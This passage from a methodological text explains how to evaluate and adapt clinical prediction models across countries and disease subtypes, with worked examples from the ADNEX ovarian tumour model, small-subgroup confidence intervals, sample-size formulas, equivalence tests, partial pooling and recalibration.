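Weighting each type in the last column by its number of patients gives an average of 91.5%, the same as the overall accuracy. This average would fall only to 90.5% if the model got every borderline tumour wrong. The macro average, which counts each type equally, is 69%. That shows a problem but not which types it affects, since a model that got 69% of every type right would have the same average. The macro average can also vary widely by chance, because a type with five patients has as much influence as one with 800.

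Some papers report a micro-average, which pools the decisions about all subtypes and so mostly reflects the common ones. *Evaluation of techniques to improve a deep learning algorithm* trained a haemorrhage detector on scans from Canada, the USA and Brazil and tested it on 491 scans from India. Changes to the model raised its micro-averaged precision from 0.77 to 0.93, but this gain could have come mainly from the common types of bleed.

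The confusion matrix is the most informative of these summaries because it shows that the model classifies 20 of the 50 borderline tumours as benign and another 20 as invasive. But it includes only the final classifications, so a borderline tumour with a 51% predicted probability of being benign is counted in the same cell as one with a 99% probability. A different rule for choosing the type would also produce a different matrix.

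A one-against-the-rest AUC measures how well the model's predicted risk of one type separates that type from all the others together. Suppose the predicted risk of a borderline tumour separates borderline from benign tumours with an AUC of 0.90, but borderline from invasive tumours with an AUC of only 0.60. At a hospital with 800 benign and 150 invasive tumours, the AUC against the rest is (800 × 0.90 + 150 × 0.60)/950 = 0.85. At a cancer centre with 300 benign and 650 invasive tumours, the same model would have an AUC of 0.69. The higher AUC at the first hospital comes mostly from the easy comparison with benign tumours.

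A pairwise AUC uses only patients with the two types being compared, so the mix of types doesn't affect it. For borderline against invasive tumours, the score is the borderline risk divided by the sum of the borderline and invasive risks. A patient with risks of 60% for benign, 30% for borderline and 10% for invasive scores 30/40, or 75%. If her tumour is borderline, that score counts in the model's favour, although the model's predicted risk of a benign tumour was twice as high. The number of pairwise AUCs also grows quickly, from three with three types to ten with five.

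A model can have a high AUC and still name the wrong disease subtype. *Multi-Resolution Histopathology Patch Graphs for Ovarian Cancer Subtyping* (2024) tested several models that sort slides into the five most common types of ovarian cancer. On external data, all of them had AUCs between 0.983 and 1.000, but their balanced accuracy, which weights the five types equally, ranged from 83.7% to 99.0%. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Histopathology Foundation Models for Ovarian Cancer Subtype Classification* (2024) compared a standard network with a larger one. In most tests, the difference in balanced accuracy was statistically significant, while the difference in AUC was not. The paper also includes a confusion matrix for each external dataset, which shows which types the best model mixed up.

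### ADNEX and its ten pairs of tumour types

ADNEX is a model for women with a mass in or near an ovary. It uses age, the type of centre, a blood marker called CA125 and six ultrasound measurements to estimate the risk of five types of tumour: benign, borderline, stage I (early) cancer, stage II–IV (advanced) cancer, and metastasis from a cancer elsewhere in the body. Its developers used data on 5,909 patients from ten countries. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 external validations and found an AUC of 0.93 for separating benign from malignant tumours, with a prediction interval of 0.85 to 0.98. This result covers 9,202 tumours in 18 countries, which is stronger evidence than most clinical models have.

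Only 12 of the 47 studies measured how well ADNEX distinguishes between several tumour types. Barreñada and colleagues could combine pairwise AUCs from only five studies, which covered 23 centres in nine countries.

| Pair | Tumours of each type | AUC | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, advanced | 2,879 and 644 | 0.98 | 0.96 to >0.99 |
| Benign, metastatic | 2,583 and 186 | 0.95 | 0.90 to >0.99 |
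| Benign, early | 2,879 and 306 | 0.92 | 0.82 to >0.99 |
| Borderline, advanced | 295 and 644 | 0.90 | 0.82–0.97 |
| Borderline, metastatic | 284 and 186 | 0.87 | 0.74–0.97 |
| Benign, borderline | 2,879 and 295 | 0.86 | 0.80–0.93 |
| Early, advanced | 306 and 644 | 0.82 | 0.68–0.94 |
| Early, metastatic | 286 and 186 | 0.78 | 0.64–0.90 |
| Advanced, metastatic | 619 and 186 | 0.78 | 0.65–0.90 |
| Borderline, early | 295 and 306 | 0.72 | 0.49–0.92 |

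The overall AUC of 0.93 reflects only the four comparisons between benign tumours and a malignant type. The average AUC for those four, weighted by the number of malignant tumours, is close to that, at 0.94. The six comparisons between malignant types are excluded, and their AUCs range from 0.72 to 0.90. For borderline tumours versus early cancer, the prediction interval ranges from no better than guessing to very good.

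Doctors need both overall and subtype results because they inform different decisions. Separating benign from malignant tumours is enough to decide whether to refer a woman to a cancer centre. But a surgeon may be able to preserve the fertility of a woman with a borderline tumour, and if the tumour is a metastasis, doctors have to look for the original cancer.

The overall AUC can also hide a predictor's value. The 17-centre study described earlier, *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* (Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues, 2020), compared ADNEX with and without CA125. The AUC for benign against malignant tumours was 0.94 either way, but without CA125 the AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.72 for early against advanced cancer and from 0.78 to 0.66 for advanced cancer against metastases. CA125 was missing for 53% of the patients, and the team estimated the missing values statistically, so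 the size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain. The pooled results show a similar pattern.

Individual validations of ADNEX vary considerably on pairs of tumour types that are hard to tell apart. In *Comparison of the value of the GI-RADS and ADNEX models*, junior doctors used ADNEX on 634 tumours, and the AUC for borderline against early cancer was 0.74. *Development and External Validation of Partial Proportional Odds Risk Prediction Models* cites a validation in which it was 0.54. The latter paper also gives ADNEX a polytomous discrimination index of 0.56 to 0.58. This index is the average share of patients the model identifies correctly when given one random patient of each type. Guessing would score 0.20 and a perfect model 1.

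The mix of tumour types can raise or lower the overall AUC. For ADNEX with CA125, Barreñada and colleagues found a pooled AUC of 0.93 at oncology centres and 0.91 at other centres. *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI*, a Danish study, found the reverse, with an AUC of 0.849 at the specialist centre and 0.883 at the others. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so chance could explain either difference, but the mix of types could too. Advanced cancers are easier to identify than borderline and early tumours, so a specialist centre's AUC depends partly on how many of each it receives.

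Merging types also hides pairs that are difficult to tell apart. The image model in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence-based model* had external AUCs of 0.950 for benign, 0.870 for borderline and 0.930 for malignant tumours. Because all malignant tumours were grouped together, these AUCs do not show whether the model could tell an early cancer from a metastasis.

Even large datasets contain few cases of the rarest types. The worked example in *Minimum Sample Size for Developing a Multivariable Prediction Model* (2022) uses 3,506 ovarian tumours, of which 2,557 were benign and 120 metastatic. The 186 metastases in the pooled ADNEX results came from 22 centres, about eight per centre, too few to compare countries. The 2022 example concerns the sample size needed to develop such a model. *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023)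 still listed sample size criteria for external validation as a topic for future research.

### When subtype and country can't be separated

Pathologists in different countries may define the boundary between two subtypes differently. Suppose a model separates 100 borderline tumours from 100 early cancers perfectly, by the definitions used in its training data. If pathologists in a new country call 20 of those early cancers borderline, the model appears to find only 100 of 120 borderline tumours, or 83%, although neither the model nor the tumours have changed. Its overall sensitivity for cancer stays the same if both types count as malignant.

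In the 17-centre study, each hospital's own pathologists made the diagnosis, without central review. Van Calster and colleagues considered this acceptable because an earlier study had found no important differences between local and central reports. Researchers who lack such evidence can have one panel of pathologists re-examine a sample of slides from every country.

Studies also differ in which tumour types they include. All 47 ADNEX validations counted borderline tumours as malignant, but some other studies may leave them out because they are hard to classify. Leaving them out would raise the weighted average of the benign pairs in the table from 0.94 to 0.96.

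When a subtype comes from only one country, its effect on performance cannot be separated from the country's. Suppose country A supplies 60 tumours of a rare type and 200 of a common type, and country B supplies 800 of the common type. A model that recognises only the country, and ranks every patient from A above every patient from B, would separate the two types with an AUC of 0.90. It would correctly rank the 80% of rare-common pairs that include a patient from each country, and the other 20% would be ties, which count as half. The lung cancer slides described earlier, where one hospital supplied only one of two tumour types, had the same flaw on a smaller scale.

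Leave-one-country-out validation can't help here, because leaving out A removes the rare type from training and leaving out B leaves no rare tumours to test on. Comparing the two types within A removes the shortcut, but the result still applies only to the rare type as A's hospitals record it. The common type provides a partial check. If the model finds it equally often in A and B, A's equipment is probably not a general problem, and a poor result on the rare type is more likely to be due to the disease itself.

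A table of results by subtype and by cohort at least shows where the evidence is thin. *Prediction of OncotypeDX recurrence score using hematoxylin and eosin-stained whole slide images* comes close to providing one. Its model uses a tissue slide to estimate the result of a gene test for the risk that breast cancer will return. For moderately abnormal (grade 2) tumours, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.78 in two Israeli cohorts and one from Chicago. For lobular cancer, a less common form, the correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.43 in 23 Israeli patients and 0.13 in 71 Chicago patients. These groups are too small to show whether the model really does worse in Chicago. The paper gives no AUC for the least abnormal (grade 1) tumours, because only seven patients with these tumours in Chicago and none in Israel had a high-risk score.

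### Subtypes absent from training

A model that classifies subtypes can predict only those in its training data. Most such models calculate a raw score for each subtype, then use a function called softmax to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. The probability of a subtype is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the subtypes, so it depends only on the differences between scores.

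| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, typical tumour | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Probabilities | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Raw scores, tumour of an unknown type | −4 | −6 | −7 |
| Probabilities | 84% | 11% | 4% |

The second tumour matches none of the three types, but the model gives it the same probabilities as the first, so a doctor would see the same confident answer for both. *Multi-Resolution Histopathology Patch Graphs* acknowledges this limitation in its ovarian cancer models, which can't correctly classify tissue that contains none of the five most common types.

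Validation studies often miss poor performance on other tumour types because they include only patients with the types the model was trained to recognise. Suppose a model correctly names 95% of tumours of those types, but 10% of tumours in a new country are of other types, which it cannot name. Its accuracy on all patients there is 0.90 × 95%, or 85.5%, while a study that excluded the other types would report 95%. Reports should therefore give the number of patients excluded because of their tumour type in each country.

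Adding an "other" category helps only if the training data contain varied examples for it. Developers can also have the model flag cases whose features lie far from the training data. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* notes that such detectors catch obvious outliers but struggle with subtle differences in how images were taken. For the same reason, they could miss a rare tumour that closely resembles a common one.

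The consequences depend on whether the model must identify the subtype or only its broad category. Su and colleagues' definition of subtype robustness requires only the correct broad category, and a model may well recognise an unfamiliar cancer as malignant. To test this, developers can leave out one malignant type at a time, train on the rest and measure how many of the excluded tumours the model classifies as malignant. For ADNEX, that would mean removing all metastases from the training data and counting how many the model then classifies as benign. The test covers only types that the developers have already collected, so a high score is weaker evidence about a cancer absent from their hospitals' data.

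## What can be concluded from small subgroups

Results by country and subtype often depend on a few patients, because every division of the data leaves fewer people in each group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) drew a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes from American hospital records. The set included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and six Hispanic women over 80. Splitting them all by sex, four age bands and four ethnic groups gave 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 people. Sensitivity is calculated from even fewer, because only patients with the condition count towards it.

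### What ten or twenty cases can show

Suppose a model flags nine of the ten patients with a rare subtype. Its observed sensitivity is 90%, but a model with a true sensitivity of 60% would do at least as well about 5% of the time. The exact 95% interval (also called Clopper–Pearson) runs between two limits:

- The lower limit is the sensitivity p at which nine or more detections would have a 2.5% chance. Solving 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025 gives 56%.
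- The upper limit is the sensitivity at which nine or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Solving 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025 gives 99.7%.

Many papers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 71% to 109% for nine successes in ten. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) warns that this formula is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. It suggests the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures before the calculation. Nine of ten becomes 11 of 14, and the interval becomes 57% to 100%.

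A perfect result needs a confidence interval too. If a model misses a share q of all cases, the chance that it misses none of 20 is (1 − q)²⁰. This chance is 5% when q is about 14%, so a model that misses none of 20 cases could still have a miss rate of about 14% (a one-sided 95% bound). To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, researchers would need 59 cases with no misses.

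A large number of people without the disease can't make up for a shortage of cases. With five cases and 500 people without the disease, the AUC is based on 2,500 pairs, but every pair includes one of the five cases. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.85 would extend about 0.2 on either side.

### A kidney model tested on 58 patients

Qian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and explaining poor prognosis in diabetic kidney disease*, trained eight algorithms on 134 patients at a hospital in Changchun, China, to predict death, dialysis or a kidney transplant. They tested the best four, unchanged, on 58 patients from another hospital about 200 km away. The highest AUC was 0.834 (95% confidence interval 0.713 to 0.929), and they describe this result as showing "strong generalizability".

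Based on the interval, the model almost certainly ranks patients at the second hospital better than chance, but its true AUC there could be anywhere from fair to excellent. The second hospital is a branch of the first, and the researchers used the same entry criteria at both, so the test is evidence about another site in the same hospital group, not about other countries. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that all their patients had the same ethnicity. They don't list calibration among their performance measures.

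The paper also compares the result with an earlier test on 34 patients from the first hospital, where the same model had an AUC of 0.788 (0.604 to 0.949). It takes the wide overlap between the two intervals as confirmation that performance is consistent, but wide intervals overlap easily. The difference between the two AUCs is 0.046, with a 95% interval of about −0.16 to 0.25, estimated from the published figures. The data are therefore compatible with either a substantial drop or a substantial rise at the second hospital.

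The paper's other figures for the 34 patients imply that only 13 had a poor outcome. The model found nine of them, which the paper reports as a recall (sensitivity) of 0.692. The exact interval for that recall is 0.39 to 0.91.

Even a correct interval leaves out the uncertainty from the development data, because it treats the model as fixed. A different set of 134 training patients would have produced a somewhat different model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) splits the total uncertainty into parts from the development data and the validation data. In its case study, the development data contributed 12% of the variance for the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted risks) and 78% for the calibration slope. An interval for the slope that included both parts would be about 2.1 times as wide as the usual one.

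A hospital that plans to use a particular model still needs the ordinary interval, which describes that model. The wider interval matters more to someone judging how strong the evidence behind the model is. It may also matter more in places where a subgroup that was rare in the development data is common. With only a few such patients, the developers could estimate the relevant weights only roughly, so predictions for this subgroup are less certain.

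### How many patients are enough

Estimating a sensitivity p to within ±d requires about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d² patients with the disease. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, this is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0025, or about 140. Dividing by the prevalence gives the size of the whole cohort, which is 1,400 patients if 10% have the disease and 7,000 if 2% do. Whittle and colleagues use the same formula and generally suggest a 95% interval no wider than 0.1, which is equivalent to a margin of 0.05.

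The formula can give too small a sample when the expected sensitivity is close to 100%. In one of Whittle and colleagues' examples, the expected sensitivity is 98.8%, and the formula gives a sample of only 42 patients, 19 of them with the outcome. If the model flagged all 19, the exact confidence interval would be 82% to 100%, nearly twice as wide as planned. This does little harm in practice if researchers also calculate sample sizes for the other measures, which usually need more patients.

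Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how many more patients are needed. Their example is a new test of the British covid-19 deterioration model mentioned earlier, in which they expect 43% of patients to deteriorate. The table combines their figures with those of Whittle and colleagues for the same model.

| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients needed | Of these, with the outcome |
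|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.10 | 347 | 149 |
| Sensitivity at a 30% threshold | 0.10 | 413 | 178 |
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Negative predictive value at a 10% threshold | 0.10 | 933 | 402 |
| Calibration slope | 0.30 | 949 | 408 |

The study therefore needs 949 patients. Riley and colleagues also simulated 100 validation studies of 100 patients each, using a model whose predicted risks were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100%. A team with only one such study could easily report miscalibration that did not exist.

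By the same method, the kidney study would have needed about 260 patients to estimate the AUC alone to within 0.05, if poor outcomes were about as common as in the development data.

An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. Researchers still use it. *Development and internal-external validation of a risk prediction model for acute pain*, a 2026 study of liver cancer patients, used it to set a sample size of 400, based on an expected outcome prevalence of 25%. Riley and colleagues object that the rule ignores the model and the setting. For the observed/expected ratio, the required number of patients is (1 − φ)/(φ × SE²), where φ is the prevalence and SE is the target standard error of the ratio's logarithm. This number rises steeply as the outcome becomes rarer. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a 2025 paper on complications after ovarian cancer surgery,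 calculates that validating a future model with an AUC of 0.7 would take 416 patients if the outcome affects half of them, 1,538 at 20% and 18,839 at 2%.

Researchers can apply the same formulas to each subgroup. If a subtype makes up 5% of cases, a study needs 2,800 cases in total to include 140 of that subtype. Assessing calibration may take even more, because patients in a subgroup often resemble one another more than patients in the whole cohort do, and Riley and colleagues found that a narrower case mix raises the number required for the calibration slope. Sample-size methods designed for subgroups are recent and mostly concern building models. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) cites a series by Riley, Collins and others on developing or updating "fair and precise" models.

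All these calculations start from guesses about prevalence and performance. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, also from 2026, extends Riley's formulas and considers the expected gain in net benefit as well as precision.

Most multi-country studies use existing data and can't recruit more patients. Riley and colleagues suggest running the sample size calculation in reverse, to find how wide the confidence intervals will be with the patients available. Researchers can then decide, before they see any results, which subgroups are too small to assess.

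### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal performance

Suppose a model flags 180 of 200 cases in the main group (90%) and 16 of 20 in a subgroup (80%). A standard test finds no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −8 to 28 percentage points, so the model could be missing a much larger share of cases in the subgroup. Papers often report this as equal performance. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a 2026 article on this mistake, calls such a result an absence of evidence for a difference.

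In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin δ, the largest gap they would accept, and assume that the true gap is at least that large until the data show otherwise. The usual procedure, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction, and both must reject a gap of δ or more. If each test uses the 5% level, the procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves this and recommends publishing the interval with the margin, so that readers can apply a margin of their own.

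The following hypothetical results use a margin of 5 points.

| Flagged in main group | Flagged in subgroup | Gap in points (90% interval) | Ordinary test | Equivalent within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 of 200 | 16 of 20 | 10 (−5 to 25) | not significant | not shown |
| 1,800 of 2,000 | 1,780 of 2,000 | 1 (−0.6 to 2.6) | not significant | yes |
| 18,000 of 20,000 | 17,800 of 20,000 | 1 (0.5 to 1.5) | significant | yes |

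The ordinary test finds no significant gap in either of the first two rows, although only the second supports a claim of equal performance. In the third row it detects a gap that is too small to matter. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which deals with gaps between groups of customers, prefers equivalence tests for the same reason. Under ordinary testing, a model passes unless the data prove a gap, so real gaps can go undetected in small datasets.

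Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, since almost any gap counts as "equivalent" if the margin is wide enough. This is a clinical choice, because a margin of 5 points means accepting up to five more missed cases per 100 in the subgroup. If only worse performance matters, one of the two tests is enough.

If a model's true sensitivity is 90% in two groups, a study needs about 620 cases in each to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin of 5 points. A subgroup with 20 cases can't realistically meet that standard, because the 90% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends about 11 points on either side of the estimate. It remains unknown whether the model works as well in such a subgroup.

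A real gap does not always mean that the model is at fault, either. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even the best possible model generally performs unequally when groups differ in case mix or prevalence, as in the earlier example of two countries with different age ranges. They suggest weighting the whole test population to match the subgroup's predictors, outcomes or predicted risks, then comparing performance again. If the gap disappears after matching on the predictors, the difference in patients is enough to explain it. This doesn't show that the model is good, since a badly fitted model can pass the same check. They recommend using the weighted comparison alongside the unweighted results.

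### Forty cells

A study with eight countries and five subtypes has 40 combinations. If the model works equally well in all of them and the researchers test each one at the 5% level, they should expect two false alarms. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, if the tests are independent.

Results from small subgroups will vary widely by chance. Suppose a study has 40 subgroups with 20 cases each, and the true sensitivity is 90% in all of them. On average, about five subgroups will show 100% sensitivity, and there is an 83% chance that at least one will show 75% or less. A paper could present the highest results as proof that the model works in those countries, or the lowest as proof of bias, and both conclusions would be wrong.

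The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 40 cells would need a p-value below 0.00125. This prevents most false alarms but makes real failures harder to detect, especially in small cells.

*Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) shows how hard such results are to interpret. The study tested models of outcomes after heart transplantation for differences in calibration by sex and by race or ethnic group. Three of 112 tests had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5.6 expected by chance, and none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. But one of the three compared a calibration slope of 0.40 in Black recipients with 0.83 in White recipients. A gap that large would matter if it were real, so it should be checked in new patients.

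Naming a few important groups before the analysis reduces the number of tests. Collins and colleagues expect researchers to examine groups such as sex and ethnicity, especially in large samples. In one such analysis, Collins and Altman found that the Framingham heart-risk score overestimated risk in men of all ages.

A list of subgroups made beforehand can miss combinations that nobody thought of. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes an algorithm that searches for them. It sorts the patients by each characteristic in turn and compares the running totals of observed outcomes and predicted risks. A large gap between the totals means that the model is miscalibrated for some values of that characteristic. The algorithm splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of miscalibration, corrects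 for the number of characteristics tested, and repeats the search within each part. In six models of death after a heart attack, it repeatedly found differences by age, sex, blood pressure and severity of heart failure.

Neher and Wolfson recommend checking the groups in independent data and repeating the analysis without the smallest ones. They also point out that the effect of treatment can look like a fault in the model. If doctors treat a high-risk group effectively, fewer of its patients die than the model predicted, even if the prediction was right for untreated patients.

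### Partial pooling

Instead of choosing between a noisy estimate for a small group and the overall average, researchers can combine the two. Partial pooling moves each group's result towards the average, and moves uncertain results further:

estimate = average + w × (group's result − average), where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

As in the earlier calculations for countries, τ is the standard deviation of true performance between groups, and SE is the standard error of the group's result. Suppose the average sensitivity is 90%, τ is 5 points, and the model flags 70% of cases in each of two groups, one small and one large. The standard errors in the table are calculated from the 90% average because the rate observed in a tiny group gives an unreliable estimate of its standard error.

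| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 14 of 20 | 350 of 500 |
| Standard error | 6.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Weight w on the group's own result | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Partially pooled estimate | 83% | 71% |

If the small group's result is bad luck, as it often is for the worst of 40 cells, 83% is a better estimate than 70%. Herlihy and colleagues tested several methods of this kind on samples from the diabetes data and checked the estimates against more than 70,000 hospital admissions. All the methods were substantially more accurate than estimating each group separately, particularly for groups of 25 patients or fewer.

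But pooling can conceal a real failure. If the model truly finds only 70% of cases in the small group, the pooled estimate of 83% is 13 points too high, and its 95% interval (about 75% to 91%) excludes the true value. The exact interval from the 14 of 20 cases (46% to 88%) includes it. The formula is based on the assumption that the groups vary moderately around a common average. With a τ of 5 points, a true sensitivity of 70% is almost impossible under that assumption, which may not hold for a subtype that was absent from the training data.

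A simulation suggests that partial pooling sometimes works almost as well as separate estimates, even for a subgroup that differs from the rest. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated drug effects in subgroups, one of which got no benefit from the drug. Using the overall effect for that subgroup gave 95% intervals that included the true effect only 15% of the time. Partial pooling raised this to 93%, close to the 95% for separate estimates. For whichever subgroup looked worst, the intervals included the true effect 91% of the time with partial pooling and 81% with separate estimates, because the worst-looking result is usually partly bad luck. Results for a model's sensitivity could differ, and they depend on how many patients each group has and how far the failing group is from the rest.

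Researchers who use partial pooling should publish the unpooled results alongside the pooled ones and exclude from the pool any group they have reason to expect will behave differently.

### How to report small groups

Herlihy and colleagues note that researchers tend to drop very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other". Both practices can hide a failure. If a model flags 21 of 25 cases in a merged group, the 84% rate looks acceptable, but the model could have flagged 19 of 20 cases of one subtype and only 2 of 5 of another.

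A better report lists every group that the researchers named beforehand, including the ones they can't assess. This is how part of such a table might look:

| Country and subtype | Cases flagged | Sensitivity (exact 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A, common form | 372 of 400 | 93% (90–95%) |
| A, rare form | 9 of 10 | 90% (56–99.7%) |
| B, common form | 132 of 150 | 88% (82–93%) |
| B, rare form | 3 of 3 | too few to estimate |
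| C, rare form | 0 of 0 | no cases |

The counts matter most, because readers can calculate a confidence interval from them but can't recover them from a percentage. For specificity, the table should give the number of patients without the disease, and for an AUC, the numbers with and without it. If patients contributed several scans each, the table should count patients rather than scans.

The protocol should set the limit below which a subgroup is labelled "too few to estimate", for example fewer than ten cases. Otherwise researchers could apply the label only to groups with embarrassing results. Where privacy rules forbid publishing very small counts, reporting "fewer than five cases" still lets readers know that the group exists. The "too few to estimate" label is also useful for whole countries, such as the three in the anaemia study where subgroup analyses were impossible. Researchers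 should mark any group they found by searching the data as exploratory and report how many groups they searched.

Later researchers can also combine small counts. If the same model detects 15 of 18 cases in another study, with the same threshold and the same definition of the rare form, the combined result is 18 of 21, or 86%. The interval is 64% to 97%, which is still wide but far more informative than 3 of 3 alone.

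## Adapting a model to a new country, and what is then being validated

A hospital that finds a foreign model inaccurate on its own patients can use their data to adapt the model instead of rejecting it. The options range from moving the treatment threshold to training a new model from scratch. More extensive changes correct for more kinds of difference between cohorts but need more local data.

| Remedy | What it repairs | Rough amount of local data |
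|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Too many missed cases or false alarms | 140 cases, to set a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 points |
| New intercept | Risks too high or too low for everyone | The local prevalence, or about 180 cases |
| New intercept and slope | Risks that are also too extreme or too close together | About 400 cases |
| Partial retraining | Wrong weights for some predictors | Hundreds of patients for a small model |
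| Full local retraining | Wrong weights throughout, or local predictors that the old model ignores | Hundreds of patients for a small model, many thousands for a large one |

The case numbers come from the sample-size calculations in the previous section, since correcting an error takes about as much data as measuring it. The numbers would differ for another disease or model.

Checking the units takes very little effort and should come first. *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Dung and colleagues, 2024) tested British covid-19 models on records from two Vietnamese hospitals. One record gave a haemoglobin level of 11 grams per litre, which is almost impossible in a living patient. The value may have been in grams per decilitre, a unit ten times as large.

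### Correcting the predicted risks

Suppose a hospital runs a model developed in another country on 300 of its patients. The model gives 100 of them a risk of 10%, 100 a risk of 30% and 100 a risk of 60%, so it predicts 100 cases, but doctors find 66. The calibration intercept is −0.69, so the hospital corrects the risks by adding this value to every patient's log odds, which halves the odds.

| Original risk | Original odds | Halved odds | Corrected risk | Cases expected per 100 |
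|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.056 | 5.3% | 5.3 |
| 30% | 0.429 | 0.214 | 17.6% | 17.6 |
| 60% | 1.500 | 0.750 | 42.9% | 42.9 |

The new total is 65.8. A new threshold could lead to the same decisions. If the hospital wants to treat patients whose true risk is at least 25%, it can flag everyone the original model scores at 40% or higher, because halving the odds turns 40% into 25%. But doctors would still see 40% for a patient whose risk is 25%.

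With 300 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the factor of 0.5 runs from about 0.37 to 0.67, so a patient with an original risk of 30% has a corrected risk of 14% to 22%. With 30 patients, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.3, and the hospital couldn't tell whether the model overestimated the risk.

A hospital that has no diagnoses for individual patients can still correct the intercept if it knows its prevalence. The web application for *ARMD-Predict*, the antibiotic-resistance models, lets users enter their local resistance rate and applies this formula:

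corrected log odds = model's log odds − log odds of the training prevalence + log odds of the local prevalence

This is the adjustment from the earlier example of two countries with different prevalence. It assumes that resistant infections produce the same findings in both countries and differ only in how common they are.

The researchers tested the correction by training on three American hospital systems and applying the model to the fourth, in 20 combinations of model and hospital system. The expected calibration error fell in 15 of them, and the mean fell from 0.044 to 0.033. In the five combinations where prevalence differed from the training data by at least 3 percentage points, the mean fell from 0.061 to 0.037. The researchers also resampled the data to create larger differences in prevalence, and at a resistance rate of 40% the median error fell from 0.20 to 0.06. This last result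 is weaker evidence, because the resampling preserved the scores of resistant and susceptible infections and so satisfied the formula's assumption by design. The comparison between hospitals used the prevalence of the test patients themselves, whereas a real hospital would have only an earlier year's figure.

To correct the slope, the hospital also multiplies every patient's log odds by it. With a slope of 0.5, a risk of 95% becomes 81% and a risk of 5% becomes 19%. Sometimes the developers can make this correction for all hospitals. The Wang covid-19 model's predictions were too extreme almost everywhere, so halving the log odds would have helped at most hospitals, although each would still have needed its own intercept.

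Neither correction changes how the model ranks patients, so neither can raise the AUC. If that ranking is poor, the hospital has to change the model's weights.

### Retraining on local patients

In partial retraining, also called fine-tuning or transfer learning, developers start from the existing weights and continue training on local patients. They hope the model will keep the patterns that hold everywhere and relearn those that don't. Yang and colleagues compared this approach with using a British model unchanged and with training only on Vietnamese patients.

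The neural network predicted whether a patient had covid-19 from vital signs and blood tests. It was trained on 114,957 patients seen in Oxford before the pandemic and 701 with confirmed covid-19. The Vietnamese hospitals, one in Ho Chi Minh City and one in Hanoi, routinely recorded only 14 of the predictors that the British hospitals used. With those 14, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.82 across the algorithms and the four British test cohorts, 5 to 10 points lower than with the full set.

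To adapt the network, they sorted each Vietnamese hospital's patients by date. They used the earliest 20% for retraining (364 patients in Ho Chi Minh City and 322 in Hanoi) and the next 20% to set the threshold. They tested it on the remaining 60% and on every patient from the other Vietnamese hospital.

| Neural network | AUC, Ho Chi Minh City | AUC, Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
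| Trained only on Ho Chi Minh City patients | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| British model, retrained on Ho Chi Minh City patients | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| Trained only on Hanoi patients | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| British model, retrained on Hanoi patients | 0.656 | 0.650 |

In Hanoi, the unchanged model was close to guessing, so lighter remedies could not have fixed it. Its sensitivity was 83% and its specificity 16%, a total of 99%. A model that guesses has a total of 100% at any threshold.

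Starting from the British weights helped in Ho Chi Minh City but not clearly in Hanoi, where the model trained only on local patients did slightly better. Retraining at one Vietnamese hospital also improved the AUC at the other, so the two shared something that the British hospitals lacked. This may have been the type of patient rather than the country. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care at infectious disease hospitals, and many without covid-19 had another infection. The British patients came from emergency departments, where those without covid-19 could have an unrelated problem such as a broken leg. The model might therefore have needed the same adaptation for a British intensive care unit.

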